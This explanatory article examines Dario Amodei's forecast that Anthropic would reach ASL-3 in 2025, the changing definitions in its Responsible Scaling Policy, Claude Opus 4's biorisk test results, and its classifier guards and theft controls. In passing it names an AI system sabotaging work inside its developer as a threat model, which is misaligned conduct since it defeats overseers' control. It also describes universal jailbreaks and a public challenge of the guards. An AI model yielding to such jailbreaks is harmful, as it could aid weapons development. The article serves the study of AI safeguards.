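# Dario Amodei's 2024 forecast of ASL-3 models, and Claude Opus 4

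## What Amodei said, and what "ASL-3" meant at the time

In November 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said he would not be surprised if the company "hit ASL-3" in 2025. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released the model Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. Anthropic explained in its report on that decision that it applied the protections as a precaution, before it had determined that the model needed them.

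ASL stands for AI Safety Level, a term from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy that requires stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic modelled the levels loosely on biosafety levels, the US government's standards for handling dangerous biological materials. The company first issued the policy in September 2023 and rewrote it in October 2024, a few weeks before Amodei made his forecast. The rewrite changed what "ASL" referred to, so his forecast can be read in more than one way.

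### The forecast

Amodei was speaking on episode 452 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, and the show's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* includes the whole exchange. He mentions that the newest version of the RSP came out "just a few weeks ago". That version took effect on 15 October 2024, which is consistent with a November broadcast, so his "next year" means 2025.

Before asking about dates, Fridman asked Amodei to explain the policy. Amodei said that AI models could not yet cause a catastrophe, and perhaps never would, but they were improving so fast that he thought it unwise to wait for proof. He also thought that heavy rules on plainly harmless models would make safety advocates less credible, and he called it dangerous to "cry wolf". Anthropic therefore worked out an if-then policy with the non-profit METR and the researcher Paul Christiano. The company tests each new model for whether it can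 help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and for how much it can do on its own. If a model passes a set level of capability, Anthropic must impose a corresponding set of safety and security requirements. The tests should trigger these requirements early enough to leave a buffer.

ASL-1, he said, covers systems that clearly pose no such risk, such as the chess computer Deep Blue. He put the models of the day at ASL-2 because they could not replicate themselves or provide much information about making CBRN weapons beyond what Google would. He acknowledged that they sometimes did better than a search engine, but not in a way that a user could piece together from start to finish.

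Amodei said models would reach ASL-3 when they were "helpful enough to enhance the capabilities of non-state actors". He said governments could already do most of the terrible things he had in mind, while terrorists and other private groups mostly could not. A few minutes earlier, he had explained that few people are both highly trained and intent on mass murder, and that he worried a capable AI model could supply the training to those who have only the intent. At ASL-3, Anthropic would therefore add security against theft of the model by non-state attackers, and filters against misuse in a few narrow areas. ASL-4 models would strengthen even a knowledgeable state or become the main source of a given risk, and ASL-5 models could exceed humanity at these tasks.

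Fridman next asked for the timelines to ASL-3, "where several of the triggers are fired", and to ASL-4. Amodei said the matter was "hotly debated within the company". Anthropic was preparing its ASL-3 security and deployment measures, and he expected the company to be ready "quite soon". He said, "I would not be surprised at all if we hit ASL-3 next year." Some people had worried that it might come in 2024, and he thought that was still possible. He said the timing was very hard to say, but he would be "very, very surprised if it was 2030" and thought it would come much sooner. He gave no separate date for ASL-4.

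Saying that Amodei predicted ASL-3 was "likely within a year" overstates what he said. He gave no probability, and a person could say they would not be surprised by an event whether they put its chance at 40 per cent or 80. The only outcome he came near to ruling out was a wait until 2030. "Next year" also ran to the end of December 2025, some thirteen months after the broadcast. He was giving his own view rather than a company forecast, since his colleagues were arguing over the date.

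He gave no reasons for the date in his answer, but earlier in the interview he had explained why he expected fast progress in general. He said the best score on SWE-bench, a test built from real software-engineering tasks, had risen from 3 or 4 per cent to about 50 per cent in ten months, and he saw similar gains in graduate-level mathematics, physics and biology. He extrapolated from these trends and granted that they might stop. None of those figures measures a model's ability to help with weapons.

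In the RSP, a trigger is a capability result, so Fridman was asking when models would become dangerous enough to set off the policy. By adding "several", he set a stricter test than the policy, which requires only one trigger. Amodei's reply mixed the readiness of the protections with the date of "hitting" ASL-3. Fridman took hitting ASL-3 to be something Anthropic would have to detect, and he distinguished protocols for detecting it from protocols for responding to it. Amodei agreed. A minute later, Amodei said that Anthropic does not specify ASL-4 "until we've hit ASL-3". That echoes a promise in the 2023 policy, where reaching ASL-3 meant training a model with ASL-3 capabilities.

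### His other dates for ASL-3

The November forecast followed similar ones. On the podcast, Amodei recalled telling the US Senate about a year before that serious biological risks might arrive within two to three years. Counting from 2023, that means 2025 or 2026, though he was describing biological risk in general and did not name ASL-3. In its first RSP, Anthropic (2023) similarly expected the ASL-3 requirements to become relevant "in the next year or two", that is, by September 2025, and saw "a real risk" that the next generation of models would qualify.

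In an April 2024 interview for the New York Times, the journalist Ezra Klein pressed Amodei to guess when ASL-3 models would arrive. Amodei answered that ASL-3 "could easily happen this year or next year", according to a reposted transcript, *KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated*. He put ASL-4 anywhere from 2025 to 2028. The trigger for ASL-3 was misuse of biology and cyber technology. For biology, the national security community would have to find that a model substantially increased the risk of bioweapons relative to a Google search. Amodei stressed that Anthropic was still refining the test, but suggested that the model might account for 20 per cent of the total risk of biological attack, or raise that risk by 20 per cent. He said the models of that spring gave only a small uplift, meaning an improvement over what people could do with ordinary resources, and conceded that there was no direct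 hard evidence of more to come.

The year 2024 ended without an ASL-3 model. In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under the ASL-2 Standard, but in the accompanying safety report, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, it wrote of "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards". It based this on recent CBRN tests, in which people working with the model had shown some uplift on stand-in tasks. On 10 March, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said that the latest model was not ASL-3 yet, "but it's getting there", and "We may actually hit that this year." He described an ASL-3 model as one that could let an unskilled person, by following its instructions, do what today takes something like a PhD in virology. He said this would increase the number of people capable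 of such destruction from the tens of thousands to the tens of millions.

Amodei's expected date hardly moved. Every window he gave included 2025, and the only change was that 2024 dropped out once it had passed. He also didn't become noticeably more confident, although by March he had nearly a year of test results. The phrases "could easily", "not be surprised at all" and "may actually" are about equally strong. The firmest statement of the period is in the system card, and it still contains two hedges.

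### How the definition changed

Under the 2023 policy, "ASL-3" could describe a model. Anthropic defined an ASL-3 model as one that could do at least one of two things, immediately or after further training and tuning that cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

One criterion for ASL-3 was that access to the model would substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophe, which the policy took to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The increase could come from spreading dangerous abilities to more people, lowering costs or enabling new methods of attack. The baseline included search engines and textbooks but not other companies' language models, so a dangerous model still qualified even if a rival's was just as dangerous. In its shorter announcement of the policy, Anthropic compared the risk with "non-AI baselines".

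The other was autonomy, which that announcement called "low-level autonomous capabilities". A model qualified if it succeeded at 50 per cent, in aggregate, of a list of tasks that Anthropic regarded as early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help.

Both tests concerned a model's underlying knowledge and abilities. Its refusals were irrelevant, since a thief could cheaply train them away. Anthropic also set its evaluations to trigger somewhat below the capability level that worried it. A model could therefore trigger the ASL-3 evaluations without reaching the ASL-3 level of danger, and the policy allowed the company to reassess and conclude that the evaluations had been too sensitive.

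Anthropic was already using the term in two ways in 2023. It explained in a footnote that "ASL-N" primarily referred to a set of safety measures, but that it was "colloquially useful" to also apply the term to models that needed those measures.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect on 15 October 2024 and was in force at the time of the podcast, dropped the colloquial use of "ASL" for models. It defines an ASL Standard only as a set of technical and operational measures. The ASL-3 Standard requires deployment measures that withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and security measures that protect the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft by non-state attackers. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records the change under the heading "ASL definition changed" and notes that the term "previously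 also referred to models".

Version 2.0 instead describes dangerous models using two capability thresholds, a new concept. Each threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which Anthropic must upgrade its safeguards.

- The CBRN threshold is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. It calls for both halves of the ASL-3 Standard. In the version in force when Claude Opus 4 came out, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it bears the name CBRN-3.
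- The AI research threshold is the ability to automate fully the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or to speed up AI development dramatically. It calls for at least the security half.

This CBRN threshold is narrower than the misuse test of 2023. It covers only help to people with basic training, and that help must extend to deploying a weapon. It also leaves out cyberattacks, which the 2023 policy had listed beside CBRN weapons. Version 2.0 put cyberattacks on a watch list, with a commitment to keep studying them but no threshold.

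Anthropic replaced the autonomy trigger with a checkpoint, the ability to carry out independently a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. A model that reaches the checkpoint must undergo more testing, but does not have to meet the full ASL-3 standard. Anthropic aims to have the ASL-3 security measures in place, or nearly so, by then. Anthropic explained in the changelog that the 2023 trigger had been a stopgap while the company learned more about the threats, and that it no longer believed abilities at that level called for ASL-3. A model that passed half of the 2023 autonomy tasks and did nothing else alarming would have been an ASL-3 model in September 2024, but by November it would not have required ASL-3 protections.

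Version 2.0 also requires Anthropic to make an affirmative case that a model is far enough below each threshold. If it cannot, it must "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" and apply the ASL-3 safeguards. The policy can thus require ASL-3 protections for a model that nobody has shown to have passed a threshold.

Amodei kept using the old vocabulary. A few weeks after the change, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that "today's models are what's called ASL-2". When Fridman listed the areas that ASL-3 covers as cyber, bio and nuclear, Amodei repeated them and added model autonomy. His list was closer to the 2023 policy than to the one then in force. He knew the new text, because he described its switch to testing for AI research ability in the same conversation. In March 2025 he still spoke of "an ASL-3 model".

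### Three things "hitting ASL-3" could mean

Under the policy in force that November, Anthropic reaches ASL-3 when it activates the ASL-3 Standard for a model. Amodei's answer gives this reading some support, since he began with the progress of the protections. But the company can decide to activate the Standard early, out of caution, and that decision is partly his. The system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet explains that the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer make the final decision on a model's level. On this reading, his forecast was partly a statement of plans.

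On a stricter reading, the forecast comes true only if a model crosses one of the capability thresholds in version 2.0, in practice the CBRN threshold. This reading fits the question, which was about triggers, and makes the forecast a claim about what AI models would be able to do. It is less clear how to apply it when Anthropic can neither show that a model has crossed the threshold nor rule it out. The policy requires the same safeguards in that case as for a model that has crossed the threshold, but a forecast about capabilities need not treat the two cases alike.

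The last possibility is that a model meets the 2023 definition of an ASL-3 model. This reading is the closest match to how Amodei talked, since he said that models "are" ASL-2 and used a Google search as the baseline. It is also the easiest of the capability tests to pass, because cyberattacks count, as does help to people with more than basic training, and early signs of autonomy are enough on their own. After October 2024, Anthropic no longer classified its models this way, so anyone who prefers this reading has to apply the old definition to the published test results.

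## Whether Claude Opus 4 had the capabilities that call for ASL-3

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 alongside a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, and announced that it had activated the ASL-3 Standard for Opus 4. It had not yet determined whether Opus 4 had definitively passed the capability threshold, and said it needed more detailed study to do so. But it wrote that the model's knowledge of CBRN weapons had improved so much that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Anthropic had been able to rule out those risks for every earlier model, and it still did so for Sonnet 4. It ruled out the need for ASL-4 for both models. The company called the activation "precautionary and provisional" and said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold.

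The threshold in question was CBRN-3, significant help with such weapons for people with basic technical training.

### Why doubt was enough

The RSP requires ASL-3 safeguards unless Anthropic can show that a model is far enough below the threshold, even if outsiders improve it with widely available techniques. Anthropic must map the most likely routes to harm and produce strong test evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills. It must test versions without safety training, using the resources a realistic attacker would have, and estimate how much the results might improve before the next round of tests. The policy requires a margin below the threshold because someone might steal or fine-tune the model in the months after testing.

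The policy says that Anthropic might lack this proof for "a substantial period", when models are "not demonstrably close to the Capability Threshold" but Anthropic still cannot rule out the risk to its own satisfaction.

Once Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the threshold, its policy required it to apply the ASL-3 Standard to Opus 4. The Claude 4 system card, the safety report released with the models, accordingly lists the standard as "required". Anthropic's announcement made the decision sound voluntary by stressing that the policy allowed it to "err on the side of caution". "Precautionary" is a fair description of the evidence, but the company had discretion only in its earlier judgement about whether that evidence was good enough to rule out the threshold.

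Most of Anthropic's evaluations are "rule-out" tests, which can show that a model is below a threshold. "Rule-in" tests, which can show that a model has crossed one, are harder and usually need human volunteers. For this release, Anthropic concentrated on ruling out ASL-4 for both models and ASL-3 for Sonnet 4, rather than on proving that Opus 4 had crossed CBRN-3. The lack of such a finding is therefore weaker evidence against the capability than it might seem.

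### The planning trial

The most direct evidence is a controlled trial that Anthropic described in the system card. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups could also use a Claude model without its safeguards, along with its extended-thinking and research tools. Anthropic recruited the participants through two outside firms, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

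The control group scored an average of 25 per cent (±13 points), the Sonnet 4 group 42 per cent (±11), and the Opus 4 group 63 per cent (±13). Anthropic measures uplift as the ratio of the assisted score to the control score. It reports an uplift of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4, compared with 1.53 for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. The Sonnet 4 group used an early version that was probably weaker than the released model, so the gap between the two new models may be smaller. All participants made critical failures, so presumably none of their plans would have worked as written.

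Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that an uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's result was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

The arithmetic supports that caution. With a control score of 25, an uplift of 2.8 corresponds to an assisted score of 70 per cent, only seven points above the Opus 4 average. Anthropic did not say what its "plus or minus" figures measure. If 13 points is the spread between participants, then with about nine people in a group, the standard error of each average is 13 ÷ √9, or a little over 4 points, and the usual formula for the error of a ratio gives an uplift of about 2.5 ± 0.5. If 13 points is already the standard error, the uplift is about 2.5 ± 1.4. Both ranges include 2.8.

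Most of this uncertainty comes from the control group, since 13 points is half of its 25 per cent average but only a fifth of the other group's 63. If the control group had averaged 22 per cent, the uplift would have been 2.86, above the threshold of 2.8, and if it had averaged 30, the uplift would have been 2.1. The trial is too small to show which side of the threshold the true figure is on. It is better evidence that Opus 4 helped at all, because the 38-point gap between the groups is about six standard errors on the narrower reading and two on the wider one.

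### The other biological tests

Deloitte's biosecurity staff also questioned the models for three days, using versions with and without safeguards. They wrote a report on whether releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk, rather than scoring it against a pass mark. For Opus 4, they noted substantially increased risk in certain parts of the path to a weapon, but also critical errors that would have stopped many actors from succeeding. Sonnet 4 performed much like Sonnet 3.7.

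Opus 4 also did well on two long virology tasks, in which it worked as an agent through a multi-step process. A score below 0.50 would rule out ASL-3, and a score above 0.80 would count towards ruling it in. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one task and 0.72 on the other, so it passed the upper threshold once, though Anthropic wrote in the card only that the scores increased its level of concern. Both scores measure success over five attempts, which is generous if a novice can't tell which attempt is right. Anthropic made the same point in the card about a different biology test.

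Other results were less alarming. On 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 beat experts on 17, below the threshold of 27, and Sonnet 3.7 had beaten them on 18. Anthropic considered the human grading of this test unreliable. No model completed an end-to-end test of evading the safety screening that DNA suppliers use. On a multiple-choice virology test, Opus 4 passed Anthropic's threshold, which was the human experts' average of 22.1 per cent. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed it too, and Anthropic had still ruled out ASL-3 for that model.

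Some of these figures appear again in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), in a column labeled Claude Opus 4.6, a later model. The column combines results from several models because Anthropic filled gaps with the best score available. The planning trial and Deloitte review results are from Opus 4, but the virology scores of 0.89 and 0.912 are from other models, so quoting them for Opus 4 overstates the May 2025 evidence.

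| Test | Anthropic's lines for ASL-3 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 | Later models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning trial, uplift | 2.8 or less acceptable; 5 or more significant added risk | 1.70 | 2.53 | Not run for Opus 4.6 |
| Virology task 1 | Below 0.50 rules out; above 0.80 rules in | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.89 (Sonnet 4.5) |
| Virology task 2 | Below 0.50 rules out; above 0.80 rules in | 0.635 | 0.72 | 0.912 (Opus 4.6) |
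| Biological weapons questions | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 | Not listed |
| Laboratory skills (LAB-Bench) | Human level on all 4 parts | Near human level on 3 | Human level on 3 | Human level on 4 (Opus 4.6) |

The Risk Report also labels 2.8 the "ASL-3 threshold" for uplift, but in the system card 2.8 was the lower of two thresholds, and results between 2.8 and 5 fell in a grey area. A result just over 2.8 would have made ASL-3 harder to rule out but would not have proved that Opus 4 had the capability.

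The threshold covers four kinds of weapon, but almost all the published evidence concerns biology. For chemical risks, Anthropic relied on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes and ran no tests of its own. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tested for nuclear and radiological risks, but Anthropic does not publish those results. Anthropic also withheld some of its biological thresholds and scores.

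### Autonomy and cyberattacks

The autonomy results gave no separate reason for ASL-3. Anthropic used two tests for its checkpoint of two-to-eight-hour software tasks. The first used 42 hard problems from SWE-bench, and a model had to solve more than half on average to pass. Opus 4 averaged 16.6, or about 40 per cent. The second was a single programming task, removing near-duplicate lines from a file, and a model had to reach a set quality in at least 20 per cent of attempts. Opus 4 reached that quality in 15 of 46 attempts, or 33 per cent. After both new models passed the second test, Anthropic stopped treating it as a valid way to rule out the checkpoint.

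Opus 4 passed one narrow task and clearly fell short on another test, which does not show that it could do the wide range of tasks the checkpoint calls for. Reaching the checkpoint alone would not have required ASL-3 safeguards, and Opus 4 was further from the threshold for automated AI research. It scored 0.355 on a set of research tasks where a score below 0.6 ruled out having reached that threshold, and none of the four Anthropic researchers who tried the model thought it could replace a junior colleague.

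Cyberattacks had no formal threshold in the 2025 policy, but they are relevant under the 2023 definition of an ASL-3 model. Opus 4 solved 12 of 15 web-hacking challenges, 8 of 22 in cryptography and 2 of 4 that involved attacking a network of machines. One of the network solutions was the first by any Claude model without special assistance. Anthropic concluded that neither new model had catastrophically risky abilities in this area. The case that Opus 4 was an ASL-3 model in any sense therefore depends mostly on its abilities in biology.

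### What Jared Kaplan told TIME

On the day of the release, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that a person could try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible" (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). He also said that Opus 4 had performed significantly better than both Google searches and earlier models in the uplift trials.

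Kaplan did not claim that the model had crossed the threshold, though the first remark, on its own, sounds as if he did. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky", he told Perrigo in the same interview. He said the company thought the model was close enough that it could not rule the risk out, and that further tests might let the model return to ASL-2. This was also Anthropic's official position. The "modeling" he mentioned is probably the probabilistic model that Anthropic uses to translate test results into real-world risk. In the system card, the company admitted that it was not sure how well that translation works.

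### Do the tests measure real danger?

Three weeks after the release, Ho and Berg (2025) of the research institute Epoch AI reviewed eight AI companies' biological tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They credited Anthropic with publishing more than its rivals but found the planning trial hard to interpret. Outsiders could not see the grading rubric or learn where the uplift thresholds of 2.8 and 5 came from. The control score was 25 per cent, so a fivefold uplift would need a score of 125 per cent. If scores stop at 100, no model could have reached the upper threshold in this trial. Anthropic did set an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but did not define the term.

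Their broader objection was that building a weapon takes more than a written plan. It also takes manual skill, which people acquire in a laboratory, and equipment that is expensive and hard to obtain unnoticed. Multiple-choice questions and planning exercises barely test either. Ho and Berg thought that sceptics may overstate the role of manual skill, since virologists do not single it out as the main obstacle, and that many people already have access to laboratories. They concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to build bioweapons, but still considered the activation largely justified because the tests could not rule this out. Their view conflicts with reading the activation as proof of danger, but not with the wording of Anthropic's decision.

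Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* answered sceptics of this kind in September 2025. It conceded that text-based trials are imperfect stand-ins that leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and an attacker's persistence. It argued that the trials still show that AI could plausibly help a non-expert more than the internet does. Everyone in the trial failed somewhere, but Anthropic added that people using the Claude 4 models had made substantially fewer critical failures than the control group.

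Anthropic also disclosed a small laboratory trial from 2024, before Opus 4 existed. Eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but all the participants did surprisingly well, and it took this as a sign that hands-on skill may be less of a barrier than many suppose. That is a reasonable guess about simple procedures, but it doesn't help the case for uplift, because people who can manage without AI have little to gain from it. Anthropic acknowledged that the trial was too small to be strong evidence either way and said it was co-sponsoring a larger one.

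### Later findings

The question was still open nine months after the release. When Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of the RSP on 24 February 2026, it wrote that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and it used biology as its example of a "zone of ambiguity". Anthropic's models now passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial had also given ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models are out before they finish.

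In the Risk Report of the same month, Anthropic wrote that it still had "significant uncertainty about the level of risk actually posed by Opus 4" and its successors. It did not know enough about the skills of likely attackers, experts disagreed about the importance of hands-on knowledge, and the company could test only stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

More testing of the same kind was unlikely to settle the question, because Anthropic had changed how it used the tests. After May 2025, it required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that scored about as well as Opus 4 or better on automated tests. It reserved the expensive uplift trials for weaker models, where the right standard was in doubt. Anthropic therefore applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 by comparing them with Opus 4, though it had never determined whether Opus 4 itself had the capabilities that call for ASL-3.

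Version 3.0 also replaced CBRN-3 with a similar threshold called CB-1. CB-1 covers only chemical and biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages", but it still depends on whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds. Anthropic wrote in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that it is "hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold". The model could give specific, actionable information that might save even experts substantial time. Anthropic applied strong safeguards but did not say that the model had passed the threshold.

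With Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic came closer to saying that a model had passed. Mythos 5 came out after Claude Opus 4.8, whose card is dated 28 May 2026, according to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*. Anthropic wrote that it remained "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes, but also wrote, "We therefore treat Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities". *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a later commentary, reports this as a statement that the model meets CB-1. Anthropic's wording is weaker, and is close to the old rule of acting as though a model had passed.

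Anthropic made the outright statement later in 2026, with the next version, Claude Mythos 5.1: "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities". It added that it held its judgement on chemical and biological risks with some uncertainty. An earlier finding of this kind would be surprising, because the two models released between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, did not advance Anthropic's capability frontier, and the company had already declined to give a firm judgement on Mythos Preview.

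These judgements do not apply to Opus 4. The Mythos models are far more capable, and the human trials reported in their cards mostly used people with doctorates, whereas the 2025 planning trial used novices. Anthropic has also said that it may put less effort into deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold once adequate safeguards are in place. The February 2026 Risk Report discusses Opus 4 by name but does not determine whether it crossed the threshold. Anthropic published a second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* mainly reports a higher estimate of the risk from misaligned models and a gap in the safeguards, neither of which is a finding about Opus 4's capabilities.

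## Whether the ASL-3 protections were in force

If "hitting ASL-3" means activating the ASL-3 Standard, the announcement of 22 May 2025 establishes that Anthropic decided to do so. The announcement is weaker evidence that the protections worked, because Anthropic assessed them itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to judge that its safeguards met the standard before releasing the model, but did not require anyone outside the company to agree.

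In October 2024, a month before the podcast, Anthropic published non-binding plans for its ASL-3 safeguards. They included vetted access, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring after the fact, a procedure for responding to new attacks, and a long list of security controls. The safeguards it activated seven months later closely follow those plans and also fit Amodei's description on the podcast.

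### Protections against misuse

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains how the company interpreted the deployment half of the standard, which requires safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic expected that a novice trying to make a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it worried most about universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get a model to answer most questions in a forbidden field without much loss of quality. It did not intend the new measures to block single facts that anyone can look up, or misuse unrelated to these weapons.

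The main barrier is a set of classifier guards, separate language models that monitor Claude's inputs and outputs and block dangerous content as it appears. To train them, Anthropic sorted possible uses into prohibited ones, clearly acceptable ones, and ones that might be legitimate but relate to the threat. It then generated artificial examples of each kind.

At launch the guards covered only biological weapons, as Anthropic disclosed in a footnote to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its report on the measures. The shorter announcement gives the impression that the guards covered all four kinds of CBRN weapon. For chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, the main barrier was presumably still the model's training to refuse, which ASL-2 already required.

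Anthropic added several other measures around the guards:

- More powerful classifiers check conversations afterwards, when speed no longer matters. They cannot stop an answer, but they can reveal a jailbreak that the guards missed.
- A bug bounty pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks, and outside firms watch public forums and black markets for others.
- Anthropic can often adjust the guards against a new jailbreak within one to ten days. Deeper flaws may take weeks or months to fix.
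- Organisations with a legitimate need, such as some biology research, can get exemptions from the guards after Anthropic has vetted them by hand.

The best published evidence for the guards comes from a public challenge against an earlier version, built to block questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past it on the first of eight questions, only four got past it on all eight. Those four needed an estimated 50 hours on average, and none needed less than 33. Anthropic acknowledged that the guards on Opus 4 might be less robust, because they were smaller models and were meant to block fewer harmless requests. It found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks through its later tests and the bounty, and said it had fixes for all of them.

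Anthropic concluded that it had met the standard. It took "robust" to mean that it must identify the most likely paths to a weapon and put significant obstacles in them. It admitted that others might read the word more strictly, as requiring protection against every path or safeguards that never fail. It argued that the policy also requires monitoring and rapid repair, which would be pointless if the safeguards were supposed to be perfect. Anthropic's reading is reasonable, but it makes the claim to have met the standard fairly modest. Anthropic was claiming that universal jailbreaks had become much harder to find than when it made the commitment, when almost anyone could use them.

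### Protections against theft

Someone who steals the model weights can run the model without any safeguards. Anthropic reported more than 100 security controls to prevent such theft, many of them standard practice at other security-conscious companies. An employee who wants access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Company computers run only approved software, and changes to sensitive code need extra review.

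One control, which Anthropic considered more unusual, limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. This helps because the weights are very large. Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, but a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fill a terabyte. At 10 megabits per second, copying it out would take about nine days. A thief would have to keep up a conspicuous flow of data for that whole time, which gives the company time to notice and block it.

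In May 2025 Anthropic called these limits "preliminary". It expected them to become tight enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult, even for an attacker already deep inside its systems. It was also still reducing the number of exceptions to its controls. Security and "security-adjacent" staff made up 5.2 per cent of its employees, just within the 5 to 10 per cent that the standard anticipated.

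The standard requires strong protection against most attackers, including politically motivated hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It does not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Activating ASL-3 therefore did not mean that Anthropic could keep Opus 4 from a determined government.

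### The change eight days before the release

Version 2.2 of the RSP took effect on 14 May 2025 and narrowed the list of attackers covered. Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but now excluded any insider who was either sophisticated or state-compromised. It described this as "a minor revision, amending a footnote".

In the footnote, Anthropic defines a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than skill, as anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access. The standard still covers other employees, whom Anthropic calls "basic" insiders. After the change, Anthropic no longer had to show that it was highly protected against the people best placed to steal the weights, although they were still subject to controls such as two-party authorization.

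In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), published on the day of the release, the journalist Garrison Lovely accused Anthropic of retreating from an earlier promise. His article was about a different change, but a commenter added that Anthropic had also "quietly weakened its security requirements about a week ago". Lovely agreed and called this "a more significant walkback".

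Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog, which *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) reproduces. Anthropic argued that the danger at CBRN-3 comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely to lead to that than theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so they hardly affect the overall risk. For the threshold on automated AI research, the main worry is an AI system sabotaging work inside the company, which generally does not depend on theft.

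The argument about numbers is plausible, but a single theft could give many people an unguarded model if the thief published the weights. Anthropic warned in its report on the protections that stolen weights would give attackers the persistent, unrestricted access that its threat model is about. Anthropic's reasons also do not explain the timing. If theft by insiders had never mattered much at this level, Anthropic could have excluded it in October 2024, when it rewrote the standard and clarified which attackers were in scope.

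Anthropic has not said whether it could have met the standard without the change. Its announcement listed "mitigations against more sophisticated insider threats" among the things it would continue to improve, which suggests this work was unfinished. The activation was valid under the policy in force on 22 May, but may not have been under the one in force on 13 May or the one that applied when Amodei made his forecast.

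### The promise to define ASL-4

Lovely's main complaint was that Anthropic had still not published a full definition of ASL-4, the next level up. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and it was now treating Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. After he published, Anthropic added that the policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model was getting close to a threshold, and that these were missing.

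Both were partly right. Version 2.2 does describe capabilities that would require ASL-4, such as substantially helping a moderately resourced state's weapons programme, but for that threshold it leaves the details of the ASL-4 safeguards to "a future update". Anthropic had dropped the commitment to define the next level's evaluations in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025. It explained in the changelog that dangerous capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The summary on its website mentions the new promise but not the old one, so Lovely had some grounds for writing "quietly".

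The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change its commitments at will, noting that the board must approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable. Lovely replied that Anthropic had designed that process too, and that breaking the policy carried no penalty beyond damage to the company's reputation.

This dispute is relevant to whether Anthropic keeps its promises, but has little bearing on whether the ASL-3 protections were in force, since defining ASL-4 would not have added any protection to Opus 4. The insider exclusion is more relevant because it changed what the ASL-3 Standard required.

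### Eleven months without the guards on contractor traffic

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that the new guards had not run on any traffic through its human-feedback platforms, where contractors converse with its models and rate their answers. This lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with the guards, until April 2026. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access to the platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges.

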